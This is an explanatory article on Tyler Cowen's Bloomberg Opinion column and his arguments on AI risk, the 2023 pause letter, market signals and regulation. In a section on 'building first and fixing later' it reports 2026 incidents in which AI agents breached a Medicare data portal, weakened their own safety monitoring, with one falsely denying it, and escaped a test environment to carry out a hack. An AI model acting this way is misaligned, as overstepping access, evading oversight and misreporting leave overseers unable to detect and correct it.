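# Tyler Cowen's Bloomberg Opinion column and its arguments on AI

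## What the column was and where its AI pieces fit

Tyler Cowen is an American economist who wrote a regular opinion column for Bloomberg, the financial news company, from July 2016 until the spring of 2025. He wrote about economics, politics and culture, and in the column's last years he often wrote about artificial intelligence. Cowen wanted AI built quickly. He thought predictions of catastrophe were weakly supported, and he opposed both a pause in development and a licensing system for developers. He expected AI to bring a real but gradual increase in economic growth.

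Cowen holds a chair in economics at George Mason University and is chairman and faculty director of its Mercatus Center, a research institution that favours market-oriented policy, according to his contributor biography in Athenaeum Review, *Tyler Cowen*. He took his doctorate at Harvard in 1987. In his book *The Great Stagnation* (2011), he argued that American growth had slowed because the country had used up its easy gains, such as cheap land, mass education and big technological breakthroughs. He therefore came to AI as an economist who had already spent years on why growth is hard to raise. Since 2003 he has also written the economics blog Marginal Revolution with his colleague Alex Tabarrok.

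*Cowen joins Bloomberg View as columnist* (Roush, 2016) reported Cowen's appointment on 18 July 2016, when Bloomberg's opinion section, now Bloomberg Opinion, was still called Bloomberg View. His first piece argued from historical evidence that Turkey's economy would probably not suffer much from a recent coup attempt by part of the military. He promised readers "a counter-intuitive look at global economics", and for years AI was a small part of that. Jewish World Review, a website that reprinted many of the columns, lists about eighty earlier ones beneath its copy of Cowen's *Second-guess AI 'experts'* (2023). They run from August 2017 to March 2023, on subjects from inflation to loneliness to UFOs, and only one has AI in its headline. The list is a selection that leaves out at least one AI column, from 2020, but a proportion this low is still good evidence that he seldom wrote about AI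 in those years. By January 2025, he was opening a column by saying that he wrote about AI "a lot".

### The move to The Free Press

On 1 April 2025 Cowen announced that he was moving to The Free Press, a news and opinion start-up led by the journalist Bari Weiss. Much of his statement for The Free Press was about the appeal of a young company that could still fail and the energy he had felt in its newsroom, but one of his reasons concerned AI. He expected that "pretty soon" AI programs would write better columns than most of those the leading outlets accept. He reasoned that because no person is behind a machine's column, readers cannot relate it to what they know of a particular writer's mind. Impersonal articles built from public information would therefore lose out to AI, while writers whom readers follow as individuals would keep their value. He thought The Free Press, with its strong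 personalities, was well placed for that change.

This does not fully explain why he left Bloomberg, which already ran his pieces under his own name and often put his name in the headline. It does fit what he had been writing. Less than three months earlier, in *If You Are Reading This, AI, Please Be Kind*, Cowen (2025) advised anyone who writes, even on social media, to count AI systems among their readers.

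The Bloomberg column has ended. Fortune still called Cowen a Bloomberg columnist in May 2026, but he has not gone back. His author page at The Free Press, *Tyler Cowen*, lists columns dated from October 2025 to March 2026. Several are about AI, including "An AI Breakthrough That Will Go Down in History" (February) and "How to Lose the AI Arms Race" (March). In a later Free Press column, written in the summer of 2026 or soon after, he answered "Not much" to a friend who had asked what could stop or significantly slow AI. In *AI is about to expose you*, posted on his blog on 1 December 2026, Cowen (2026) introduced an excerpt as part of "my latest Free Press column".

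In May 2023, while Cowen was still at Bloomberg, The Free Press reprinted an essay on AI that he had first published on Marginal Revolution. The reprint was headlined "There Is No Turning Back on AI", and the essay was never part of the Bloomberg column.

### The blog and the reprints

Bloomberg kept the full column behind a paywall, and many people instead read excerpts on Marginal Revolution. Cowen posted a few paragraphs there, usually under a new title, with a line such as "That is the topic of my latest Bloomberg column". Sometimes he added remarks around the excerpt. When he posted his August 2023 column on growth as *The economic impact of AI* (2023), he interrupted the excerpt to credit one of its arguments to the economist Garett Jones. A sentence from one of these posts may therefore never have run at Bloomberg.

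The dates can differ too. Cowen's column on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, *China's DeepSeek Shows Why Trump's Trade War Will Be Hard to Win* (2025), is dated 9 January 2025 in one citation. He held back the blog version, Marginal Revolution's *What should AI policy learn from DeepSeek?* (2025), for about two weeks because he thought the column would make more sense to people later.

Syndication created still more versions. Bloomberg sold the column to other publications, partly through Tribune Content Agency, and editors there wrote their own headlines. In May 2024, for example, Cowen declared the end of the "AI safety movement", his name for the people and groups who had made catastrophic AI risk a priority. Many of them were linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. The trade magazine Financial Advisor ran the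 column as "The AI 'Safety Movement' Is Dead", while The Irish Times ran it as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more*, which sounds like advice. On his blog, Cowen put a question mark in the headline, Marginal Revolution's *The death of the AI safety movement?* (2024). He also added a qualification that the column lacks, that safety work would continue in and outside government but "AI safetyism" had peaked as an intellectual movement. Readers who know only the headlines will think he made a larger claim than he did.

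Some editors also made cuts. Cowen's May 2023 column on whether to trust AI researchers about AI's dangers was twice his usual length, he wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Who are the real AI experts?* (2023). The version in the Star Tribune, a Minneapolis newspaper, omits a passage on national security specialists and his admission that nobody had got far in modelling how AI systems might check and balance one another, let alone tested such models against data. Jewish World Review kept both passages but misdated the column 14 March 2023. Cowen mentions that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had left Google the week before, which puts the column in May.

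### The columns on AI

Cowen wrote at least two of the AI columns before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He sounds more worried in the first, from February 2017. He opened by asking why automation should turn out differently from the Industrial Revolution, which eventually made everyone richer. Econlib's *Why should it be different this time?* (2017), a reply from an economics site, quotes his answer that it probably would not be different, "and that's exactly why we should be concerned", because English workers had waited decades for their share of the gains. Cowen (2017) still favoured "full steam ahead".

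The second, from July 2020, was about GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model. Cowen explained that it guesses what text should come next, and that with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) it was ten times the size of earlier competitors. In the excerpt he posted as Marginal Revolution's *The case for GPT-3* (2020), he listed what it could or might do: translate, answer email, write some code, help with diagnoses, and perhaps one day serve as a therapist. He thought it could beat Google on many searches and give rise to a highly profitable company, but he warned that it would give bad answers to many queries, at least for the time being. The column appeared more than two years before most people had used such a chatbot. Cowen reposted its opening as Marginal Revolution's *That was then, this is now* (2025), shortly before he left Bloomberg.

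The pace of Cowen's AI columns changed after ChatGPT. The main AI columns are listed below, under Bloomberg's titles where those are known. The December 2022 and August 2023 titles come from the blog, and the 2024 and January 2023 titles come from reprints.

- February 2017, *Industrial Revolution Comparisons Aren't Comforting*: automation will pay off, but the transition may be long and painful.
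- 21 July 2020, *Artificial Intelligence Is the Hope 2020 Needs*: the promise of GPT-3.
- December 2022, *How will ChatGPT affect American government?*: interest groups could use chatbots to flood the public comment period on new regulations.
- January 2023, *AI is improving faster than most humans realize*: language models develop in jumps, and most people are unprepared.
- 16 February 2023, *Who Will Be AI's First Billionaire? Trick Question*: AI's pioneers will not get especially rich relative to how much it changes the world.
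- 3 April 2023, *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*: against the proposed six-month pause.
- 26 April 2023, *AI Could Be the End of Big Business as We Know It*: AI may let very small firms do the work of large ones.
- May 2023, *AI Experts Aren't Always Right About AI*: AI researchers are not the experts on AI's social effects.
- August 2023, *The economic impact of AI*: a noticeable but not shocking rise in growth.
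- May 2024, *The AI "Safety Movement" Is Dead*: the politics have turned towards building.
- 2024, *AI's effect on the US economy will be wildly uneven*: competitive industries will adopt AI fast, while universities and government will not.
- 9 January 2025, *China's DeepSeek Shows Why Trump's Trade War Will Be Hard to Win*: an unintended effect of US limits on chip sales.
- 17 January 2025, *If You Are Reading This, AI, Please Be Kind*: on writing for machines as well as people.
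- 30 January 2025, *China's Technology Is Now Cool Among American Youth*: the appeal of DeepSeek and the Chinese internet to young Americans.

Seven of the fourteen AI pieces appeared between December 2022 and August 2023, and several of those respond directly to that week's news. Cowen also wrote about the US Senate's forum on AI.

### The pause letter and Bloomberg's two replies

Apart from the models themselves, the biggest AI news that spring was an open letter published in late March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. More than 1,000 researchers and executives signed it within about a week. As quoted in The Conversation, the signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. According to the magazine Reason, they wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable"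 and to include "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to it.

The letter asked for a six-month pause in training new models above a certain level of capability. Laboratories could go on using and studying the models they already had. Many accounts described the request more broadly, and Cowen later called it a pause in "AI development" and, in the same column, in "AI research". The signatories' longer-term demands included new regulators, a system of auditing and certification, and a general rule that nobody should build powerful systems without first being confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable. Disagreements about the letter were often more about that rule than about the six-month pause.

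Cowen opposed a pause in AI development before his Bloomberg column on the subject appeared on 3 April. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Cowen was "very opposed to a pause" and had quickly shared the views of others who opposed it. In the column, Cowen (2023) argued that a pause would politicise AI, harm national security and achieve little.

In the same week, Bloomberg's editorial board published an unsigned piece, Bloomberg Opinion's *An AI 'Pause' Would Be a Disaster for Innovation* (2023). The two pieces are easy to confuse because their titles are similar and both oppose the letter. The 6 April reprint on the website ITPro Today adds to the confusion by listing the author as "Bloomberg News". A writer at Technology Liberation Front (2023), a technology policy blog, correctly credited the essay to the Bloomberg Opinion editors. Cowen's column did not carry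 the editorial board's authority, and the copies of his 2024 pieces distributed by Tribune Content Agency include a notice that the column does not necessarily reflect the board's opinion.

The two arguments also differ. The editors did not object strongly to a six-month pause. They wrote that a brief and partial halt probably would not do much to hold AI back, and that if it drew attention to safety it was "hard to see much harm". They objected to the general rule, which they called "a formula for outright stagnation" because no one can ever be fully confident that a technology will have only positive effects. That overstates what the signatories had asked for, since they wrote of positive effects and manageable risks, and a technology can meet that standard and still do some damage. The editors wanted government to fund research into AI risks, publish best practices and make companies be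 transparent, while existing liability and consumer law dealt with harms as they arose. Cowen, by contrast, thought that merely announcing a voluntary pause would bring in Congress and the regulators, who might then extend it indefinitely. Cowen, not the board, also made the comparison with a hypothetical six-month halt to social media in 2006, which a Bloomberg colleague quotes in BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023).

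### Existential risk

An existential risk is a risk that humanity is wiped out or permanently loses control of its future. A war or pandemic that killed many millions would not be existential in this sense if civilisation could recover from it. In his May 2024 column, Cowen named the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a former director of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, as one of the first to formulate fears about AI in these terms. Cowen sometimes used the term more loosely. In the column on experts, he wrote that AI might protect people from "other existential risks". His examples were an incoming asteroid, which could qualify, and climate change, which most people who use the strict definition would consider borderline at best.

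The pause letter warned of lost jobs and propaganda as well as the "loss of control of our civilization". Only the last of these is an existential risk, so a person could sign out of worry about propaganda without holding any view on whether AI might end the human race.

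## The case against catastrophe warnings and a pause

Cowen made his fullest case against the warnings in his May 2023 column on AI experts. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern neural networks, had begun to voice his fears publicly, so Cowen had to explain why readers should discount his judgement. In the version the Star Tribune printed, he started with COVID. He wrote that public health experts had dominated America's response although they were trained to put safety above everything else, and that the country had kept its schools closed for far too long and needlessly damaged its economy. He feared that Americans were about to trust the wrong experts again, this time about AI.

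His argument has five main premises:

- The people who build AI are not experts on its effects on society.
- The people who warn of catastrophe have not weighed the costs and benefits systematically.
- Decentralised social systems are fairly robust.
- Intelligence has many dimensions and does not decide social outcomes by itself.
- Safety comes from building systems and fixing problems along the way, "sometimes even in a hurried fashion".

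Cowen acknowledged that he could prove little of this. People's views on AI usually rest on prior beliefs, he wrote, and he declared his own: decentralised systems hold up well, the world has survived technological upheavals before, nations will always be rivals, and intellectuals too easily talk themselves into expecting doom. His faith in building and fixing followed from these. He granted that his critics start from different beliefs. They think future AI systems could easily coordinate with one another, see society as fragile, and expect more from regulation. Economists who argue about the minimum wage at least have comparable models and studies, he wrote, while the AI debates were "nowhere close to this level of rigor". That is fair, but it applies to his own side too, and the column contains little that would persuade a reader who shares Hinton's priors.

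### Who counts as an expert

Cowen's main example was Albert Einstein, who urged President Roosevelt in 1939 to build nuclear weapons and said in 1954 that the world would be better off without them. Cowen wrote that most Americans have so far found the trade-offs of nuclear weapons acceptable, and he concluded that experts from other fields often judge better than experts in the "relevant" one. One physicist who changed his mind is weak evidence for "often", though Cowen added that all such judgements are provisional.

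In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on AI safety at OpenAI, disputed Cowen's view of the people building AI. He was answering a March 2023 essay on Cowen's blog, but his point applies directly to the column. A year earlier, Cowen had said that forecasts of imminent human-level AI made his head hurt. Aschenbrenner wrote that the people who had correctly predicted the rapid progress were the same people who now worried about controlling the results. He named Dario Amodei and others who had built GPT-3 at OpenAI, then left to found the rival company Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was doing too little about safety.

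The two men were partly talking about different questions. Whether engineers can make a powerful system reliably do what its operators intend is a technical question, and the builders know most about it. How governments, companies and competing AI systems would respond to a failure is a social question, and Cowen is right that computer scientists have no special standing on it. He therefore had good reason to discount Hinton's views on unemployment, but much less reason to discount his views on control. Still, people who have predicted AI's progress well may not predict its dangers well, and those who expect AI to be enormously powerful are more likely than others to build it.

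### Uncertainty and the missing cost-benefit analysis

Cowen wanted people worried about AI to count its possible benefits for health and safety, and the possible downsides of a pause. That is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with his March essay. In the version The Free Press reprinted, he argued that nobody can predict the medium- or long-term effects of a radical technology. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which meant treating every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. Weighing benefits against downsides requires probabilities, which someone who consistently held that view could not provide.

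The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander thought the essay made a plain error. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he described the error as reasoning that because we have no idea what will happen, things will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, we would have no idea what it would do, and nobody would find that reassuring. We also couldn't list a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which is to kill us, and conclude that the risk is 1%, because we would have no reason to think they were equally likely.

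Alexander also considered whether history could give a starting estimate of the risk. No major invention has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But he replied that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced less intelligent ones, which suggests a risk near 100%. The biological comparison is imprecise, since some of those species evolved into their successors. Still, anyone who relies on the record of past inventions has to argue that AI belongs with them.

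Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% and asked for Cowen's number. Cowen had said only that it was "a distant possibility". A 1% risk is far lower than 33%, but with eight billion people it still means 80 million expected deaths. Deciding on a pause also requires an estimate of how much it would reduce the risk. Neither the pause letter nor Cowen's column on experts includes one.

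Alexander was less convincing when he said that a totally uncertain person should assign a probability of 50%. That figure depends on dividing the future into two outcomes, and he had just criticized Cowen for dividing it into many. He also didn't answer Cowen's argument that people who keep arguing about the distant future drift towards pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than a complicated world that carries on. This may well be true of some of them, and it would justify lowering their estimates slightly, but not from 33% to almost nothing without further argument.

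The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz challenged a different assumption, that catastrophe is one narrow scenario among many. In his view, once systems more capable than people are pursuing goals, most outcomes are bad for humans, and the good ones need special conditions. Much of the dispute is about whether life continues unless something specific goes wrong, as Cowen assumed, or only if something specific goes right.

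### Robust societies and the power of intelligence

Cowen doubted that even very impressive AI systems would have all the skills needed to destroy or enslave humanity. He also thought that people tend to see hostile intent in machines that have none. Everyday experience supports his first point, since the cleverest people do not run the world. But Aschenbrenner asked readers to imagine 100 million of the world's best researchers helping someone to build a bioweapon, not one very clever mind. The numbers and speed of such systems could make them dangerous even if they are not hostile and intelligence matters as little in human affairs as Cowen thinks.

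On robustness, Cowen asked who was an expert in how AI systems might check and balance one another, as human institutions do. He had conceded that nobody had got far with modelling this, so the protection he was relying on had been studied no more rigorously than the danger. Decentralised societies cope with mistakes because when one place fails, others can carry on and learn from it, but this depends on the failure staying local.

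Aschenbrenner answered with the kind of history Cowen had asked for. During the early Cold War, he wrote, stray geese nearly triggered the American nuclear early-warning system. Cowen cited nuclear weapons as a case where the experts' regrets had so far proved excessive, while Aschenbrenner thought people had barely kept the weapons under control. Civilisation's survival cannot settle which of them is right, because no historian could have written about its destruction.

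### Building first and fixing later

Cowen's favourite comparison was the printing press. In the March essay he conceded that the press had also brought the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and he connected it with Europe's wars of religion, but he would still take it "in a heartbeat". In the experts column he distrusted any argument that would also have held back the press or electricity. In May 2024 he wrote that almost nobody had worked out the press's safety problems beforehand, that nobody could have, and that people dealt with them case by case as they appeared.

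This argument works well against anyone who demands complete safety in advance. Mowshowitz admitted that the pause letter was vulnerable to it. Asked whether the signatories' reasoning would have stopped the printing press, he said firmly that their concern about extinction would not have, but for their worries about jobs and propaganda he answered "kind of, yeah". The comparison is weaker where the danger is extinction, because people have to survive a mistake to correct it. A printing press also doesn't act on its own, and its full effects took generations.

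By 2026 there was direct evidence about fixing AI problems as they arise. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026) reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. In June one agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). These cases give Cowen's view some support, because the problems came to light while the agents were doing real work or undergoing tests, the company disclosed them, and society absorbed the damage.

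But the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, and repair depends on people finding out quickly. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) describes two later cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Agents can disable monitoring without any hostile intent, and doing so makes it harder for engineers to notice what needs fixing.

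None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, so they are poor evidence either that AI will kill everyone or that case-by-case repair would cope with a system able to do irreversible harm. Sharp (2026) took a middle position in *Some of All Fears*, after OpenAI agents had broken out of a test environment and carried out a hack. He called anxiety about AI rational but said the public conversation in those September days was "absurd and irresponsible".

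### The case against the six-month pause

Cowen's column of 3 April 2023 was mostly about politics. He wrote that a pause would politicise AI, weaken national security (he was thinking of China) and achieve little, and that it might drive talented people out of some of America's most innovative companies. He also asked what proof would allow work to start again, since without a clear test politicians could keep extending the delay.

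He had given more of his reasoning a few days earlier in *The permanent pause?*, a post on his blog, Marginal Revolution. The signatories also wanted long-term regulation that included tracking large computing facilities. Cowen asked whether regulation worked that well even in simpler fields, and how well the signatories expected Congress to handle the next fight over the debt ceiling. He cited an old Washington saying that nothing is so permanent as the temporary. He also doubted that laboratories could keep improving their safety testing while pausing progress, since the two might not be separable. Less fairly, he took the lack of practical proposals as evidence that the signatories were bad at predicting the future, though people who are naive about Congress can still be right about AI.

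Mowshowitz objected that the pause was not a government programme. He wrote that at most four laboratories could train a model beyond GPT-4 within six months, and that the signatories were asking them to agree among themselves to pause. He was right about the first step, but the signatories' fallback was a government moratorium, so it was reasonable for Cowen to ask how that would go.

Cowen's question about restarting was harder to answer. Mowshowitz conceded that the signatories' demand for confidence in advance was close to a de facto ban. He would have required certainty only that a system could be contained and posed no existential risk. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, pressed the signatories on the same point. He noted that the strictest camp, around the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, had an answer, which was to resume when people understand AI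 systems deeply enough to explain their safety mathematically. That test is clear, but it implies a halt of unknown length, which is roughly what Cowen had accused the signatories of inviting.

The column's other objections depend heavily on the fear that the pause would be extended. If six months was too short to achieve anything, it was probably also too short to do much harm to national security or the supply of talent. Mowshowitz expected the direct effect on progress to be very small, because laboratories could keep collecting data and refining existing models, then train a better one six months later. Cowen therefore needed to show that a short pause would probably become a long one. He offered a proverb and the record of American regulation, which give the claim some support, but it was never tested because no pause took place.

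Cowen compared an AI pause to a halt in social media in 2006 to show how little a pause would teach anyone. Social media's effects were hardly obvious then, he wrote in the passage quoted in BusinessWorld, and people still dispute them. The comparison works well for harms that emerge slowly across a whole society, but it is less relevant to dangerous abilities that specialists can look for in a laboratory. The Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 for such abilities before its release, and Mowshowitz thought those tests were too limited and wanted time to design better ones.

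Aschenbrenner opposed the pause even though he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over twenty years, which he called "still scary high". He argued that laboratories would use the time to prepare larger training runs, and that a false alarm in 2023 would make it harder to stop later, when there might be real evidence of an imminent threat. He wanted a huge research effort on controlling AI, and a commitment by the laboratories not to release any model that had dangerous capabilities and failed independent safety checks. He agreed with Cowen that there was no way to keep the world as it was, and asked him what he proposed to do about it.

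### The declaration of May 2024

In his May 2024 column on the death of the AI safety movement, which Financial Advisor reprinted, Cowen wrote that the movement had probably peaked with the pause letter. He cited a guidance document from Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, whose working group favoured federal support for AI research and wanted to keep America's lead. He also noted that the large AI companies had all released better products that spring and that stock markets were reaching new highs. He added that top scientists were not publishing models in Science or Nature that predicted the end of the world, and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had become more optimistic in his latest book.

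The Washington evidence was good evidence about federal policy in 2024, but the academic evidence was weaker. That same week, Science published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), a warning by Yoshua Bengio, Hinton and others, although it was a policy article with no formal model. Cowen also mentioned that Bostrom's institute at Oxford had closed "due to unknown reasons", but without knowing the reasons, we can't use the closure to judge the strength of its ideas.

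Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #65* that such a claim had rarely been worse timed. Cowen had drafted the column before that month's controversies at OpenAI, and he said on Marginal Revolution that his argument did not depend on how one interpreted them. He told Mowshowitz that he was not retracting anything.

### What stock prices can reveal

Cowen argued that share prices would not be reaching new highs if the end of the world were near. But prices can rise even when investors expect a real chance of catastrophe. Suppose a share costs $100 today. Within a year, there is a 90% chance that AI succeeds and the share doubles to $200, and a 10% chance that everyone dies. An investor who holds $100 in cash instead will still have only $100 if AI succeeds, and the cash won't protect them if everyone dies. The share is worth more than cash in the only outcome where anyone can collect, so investors who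 fully believe in the 10% risk will still bid up its price. A trader who bets against the share loses money if AI succeeds and collects nothing if everyone dies.

High share prices are therefore compatible with a substantial risk of extinction. They suggest only that investors don't think extinction is almost certain, because if they did, many would sell their shares and spend the money. A smaller risk might raise interest rates, since people who may not live to use their savings have less reason to save.

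Cowen knew this objection and thought it hasty. In his 2024 Marginal Revolution post *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument*, he wrote that prices should start to fall as signs of danger accumulate, so a worried investor could profit before the end and, for example, send the money to Somalia. Some worriers had told him that the end would come as a complete surprise because advanced AI would be deceptive. He replied that they were then predicting that no future evidence or argument would persuade even a few more investors.

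Cowen made the challenge specific in August 2026. The journalist Tom Chivers had explained that betting against the market made no sense to him because he expected AI to boost the economy enormously, with a small chance that it would kill everyone. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen told worriers to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on out-of-the-money puts, which are options to sell at a price well below today's and pay only if the market falls a long way. He argued that most of the bad scenarios include a stage of visible catastrophe when the owner could cash in. He suspected that worriers declined because deep down they did not believe things would be so bad.

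The earlier example can include such a stage. Suppose the 10% chance of catastrophe consists of a 3% chance that the share first falls to $40, with time left to trade, and a 7% chance that the end is sudden. A put option to sell at $60 pays $20 in the first case, so it is worth 60 cents on average. Someone with these beliefs should consider buying it at 30 cents and refuse it at a dollar. Cowen is right that puts can make sense for someone who fears AI. But a person who refuses them may not be secretly optimistic. They may think the options are too expensive, expect little warning, or believe money would be of little use by then.

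Matthew Yglesias (2026) gave a different answer the following month in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*. He wrote that the investment advice he had received from people worried about AI safety was mostly to bet on AI, by buying Nvidia, the chipmaker, or by taking a job at Anthropic and being paid partly in shares. They think AI will become transformative and that this carries some chance of extinction. Their investment advice follows from the first claim, while the risk of extinction matters for policy. For an investor, the opposite view is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias admitted it was "a little embarrassing" that they were so hard to tell apart from the optimists.

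Cowen had already objected that purchases prove little, since a person can be wrong about everything and still earn a normal return on shares. He is right, and Nvidia's gains are not evidence of extinction risk, but they do explain why people who sincerely worry about it own the stock. Aschenbrenner later founded Situational Awareness, the AI hedge fund that, according to Cowen in The Free Press, lost $35 billion in two weeks of July 2026.

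Some people who worry about AI have a reason to buy puts that doesn't depend on a catastrophe, because governments might listen to them and impose a pause. Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) estimates that a pause would cut the S&P 500 share index by 27.8%, but warns that the number rests on fairly arbitrary assumptions.

The economist Bryan Caplan bets directly on the end of the world by paying the pessimist first. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Bet On It, 2026), he reported paying Greg Colburn $250. Colburn must repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Leaving interest aside, Colburn should expect to gain only if he thinks the chance of the end by then is above 50%. Someone who puts it at 10% should turn the bet down, so the shortage of takers shows only that few people put the chance above 50%.

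### The calls to slow down in 2026

No general pause has happened, as Cowen forecast, but his claim that the movement had peaked has not held up. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei, whom Aschenbrenner had named in 2023 among the people building AI who were worried about it, called for a slowdown in September. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him.

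That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law. Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not exist in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) rejected that scenario but insisted that AI carried many real risks.

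These events also undercut Cowen's 2024 argument that a calm market meant the worriers' ideas would not spread. By late September AI risk seemed to have "gone mainstream", in the words of Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), and more people had taken up the idea of extinction. Yet investors were worrying about overvalued shares and circular financing rather than extinction.

Cowen's column claimed that the movement had lost and that it had peaked in March 2023, and the first claim has held up better. The movement did lose in 2024, in the sense that it failed to get a pause and Washington preferred to help the industry grow. But a peak in March 2023 would mean that it was never as strong again, and by autumn 2026 it had the support of the heads of leading laboratories and a bill in Congress. On his blog, Cowen made the narrower claim that "AI safetyism" had peaked as an intellectual movement.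 One could defend that version because engineers, executives and politicians led the 2026 campaign, rather than the effective altruists he had in mind. But they were repeating the effective altruists' central worry, so the intellectual movement had hardly passed its peak.

The new supporters do not all want what the signatories wanted in 2023. Amodei opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Some people whose main concern is catastrophe still reject a pause. Leicht, for example, wrote in *Press Play To Continue* that it was becoming "the canonical bad idea in AI policy" and doubted that support for it would last.

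## Regulation and competition with China

In October 2023 Cowen spoke at a closed-door Senate forum that Chuck Schumer convened on AI research and development. Schumer's office published remarks by investors, executives and academics in *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, but none by Cowen, so the column he wrote the following week is the main record of what he told the senators.

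Cowen (2023) devoted most of *New laws to regulate AI would be premature* to speeding things up. He wanted America to admit many more skilled foreigners, especially those who work in AI, and pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton is British-Canadian and that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, is Albanian. He also wanted quicker permits for semiconductor plants, and science funders that move faster and take more risks, as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, does. He warned that the Food and Drug Administration, which many critics already thought too slow, could become a much worse obstacle if the number of candidate drugs doubled or tripled.

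### Modular regulation and licensing

For the time being, Cowen wanted to rely on "modular regulation", which means regulating AI through the bodies that already govern each use. In his example, the federal, state and local bodies that oversee medicine would regulate an AI system that gives medical advice, and each would have to decide which of its rules to change. Cowen asked whether a company should be subject to malpractice law if its system diagnoses better than human doctors but still makes mistakes. He preferred "user beware", the approach that applies when people google their symptoms, though he said the issue needed deeper consideration.

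Suppose doctors miss a disease in 100 of every 1,000 patients who have it, and an AI system misses it in 50. A company that expects fifty lawsuits may withdraw the system, and then doctors will miss 100 cases again. "User beware" avoids this, but it gives the company less reason to fix faults it could fix cheaply. Malpractice law punishes only care that falls below a professional standard, so a company whose system is better than most doctors might win many of those lawsuits. Modular regulation therefore settles who would make the rules for AI medicine but not how strict they would be. Cowen expected more regulation in some fields and less in others.

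He opposed licensing AI services "as entities unto themselves". He argued that a developer can't prove that such a general technology will do no harm, because its uses are hard to predict and some harms will be the users' fault. He also expected licensing to turn into bureaucratic or political squabbling. He thought general rules might make sense later, once people had learned what AI was best for, the industry had settled down, the risks were better known, and it was clear whether American companies had kept their lead over China's. He gave no measurable test for any of these conditions, so his position is open to the same question he had put to the signatories of the pause letter that spring, when he asked what proof would allow work to start again.

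Waiting for evidence works when the early harms are small enough to learn from. A wrong diagnosis injures one patient, and regulators can respond before many more people suffer. But if an AI system helps someone make a dangerous pathogen, the first clear evidence may be an epidemic. Modular regulation is weak here too, because no medical or legal regulator is responsible for everything a general model can do.

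In the May 2024 column, Cowen again argued for building AI first and fixing problems later, since complete safety in advance "was never a realistic prospect", as he wrote in the Irish Times version. This doesn't answer the narrower demand that companies test each powerful model for a few specified dangers, such as the ability to help make biological weapons, because such tests don't require anyone to foresee every use of a model. Cowen could reply that these dangers are too remote to justify the cost of testing, but he would then need to show that the cost is high.

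### The rush of state bills

In the same column, Cowen wrote that the biggest current obstacle to AI development was the hundreds of AI bills pending in the states. He singled out one in California that he said would require "pre-approval for advanced systems". In the passage posted on Marginal Revolution, he wrote that a rush of state bills had typically led to federal consolidation, with coordinated rules that were "not too onerous". He was not certain that the resulting law would be good.

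The California bill was SB 1047. "Pre-approval" was a loose description, since developers would have had to write safety plans and vouch for their own models but would not have needed a state licence. The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. By then others were calling for the consolidation that Cowen expected. *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (Ball and Rozenshtein, 2024) argued that only the federal government should regulate AI models themselves.

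States continued to introduce AI bills. *The Lurking Dangers in State Level AI Regulation*, from the free-market think tank AEI, cites a count of at least 762 state AI bills in 2024. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* reports that legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, the vast majority of them in the states.

Many of the laws that passed are narrow. Kak and Myers-West, who run the AI Now Institute and want stronger regulation, noted that two-thirds of states had laws against AI-generated fake pornography and half had laws on deceptive election material. These laws resemble modular regulation because each covers one use of AI, and a ban on fake pornography does little to slow the training of a new model.

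California went further by enacting SB 53 in September 2025, as did New York with the RAISE Act that December. Neither state requires a licence. Scott Alexander described the two bills' main demands in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The largest companies would have to publish a safety policy, not retaliate against whistleblowers, test whether their models can do things like hack critical infrastructure or create biological weapons, and tell the government if the models can.

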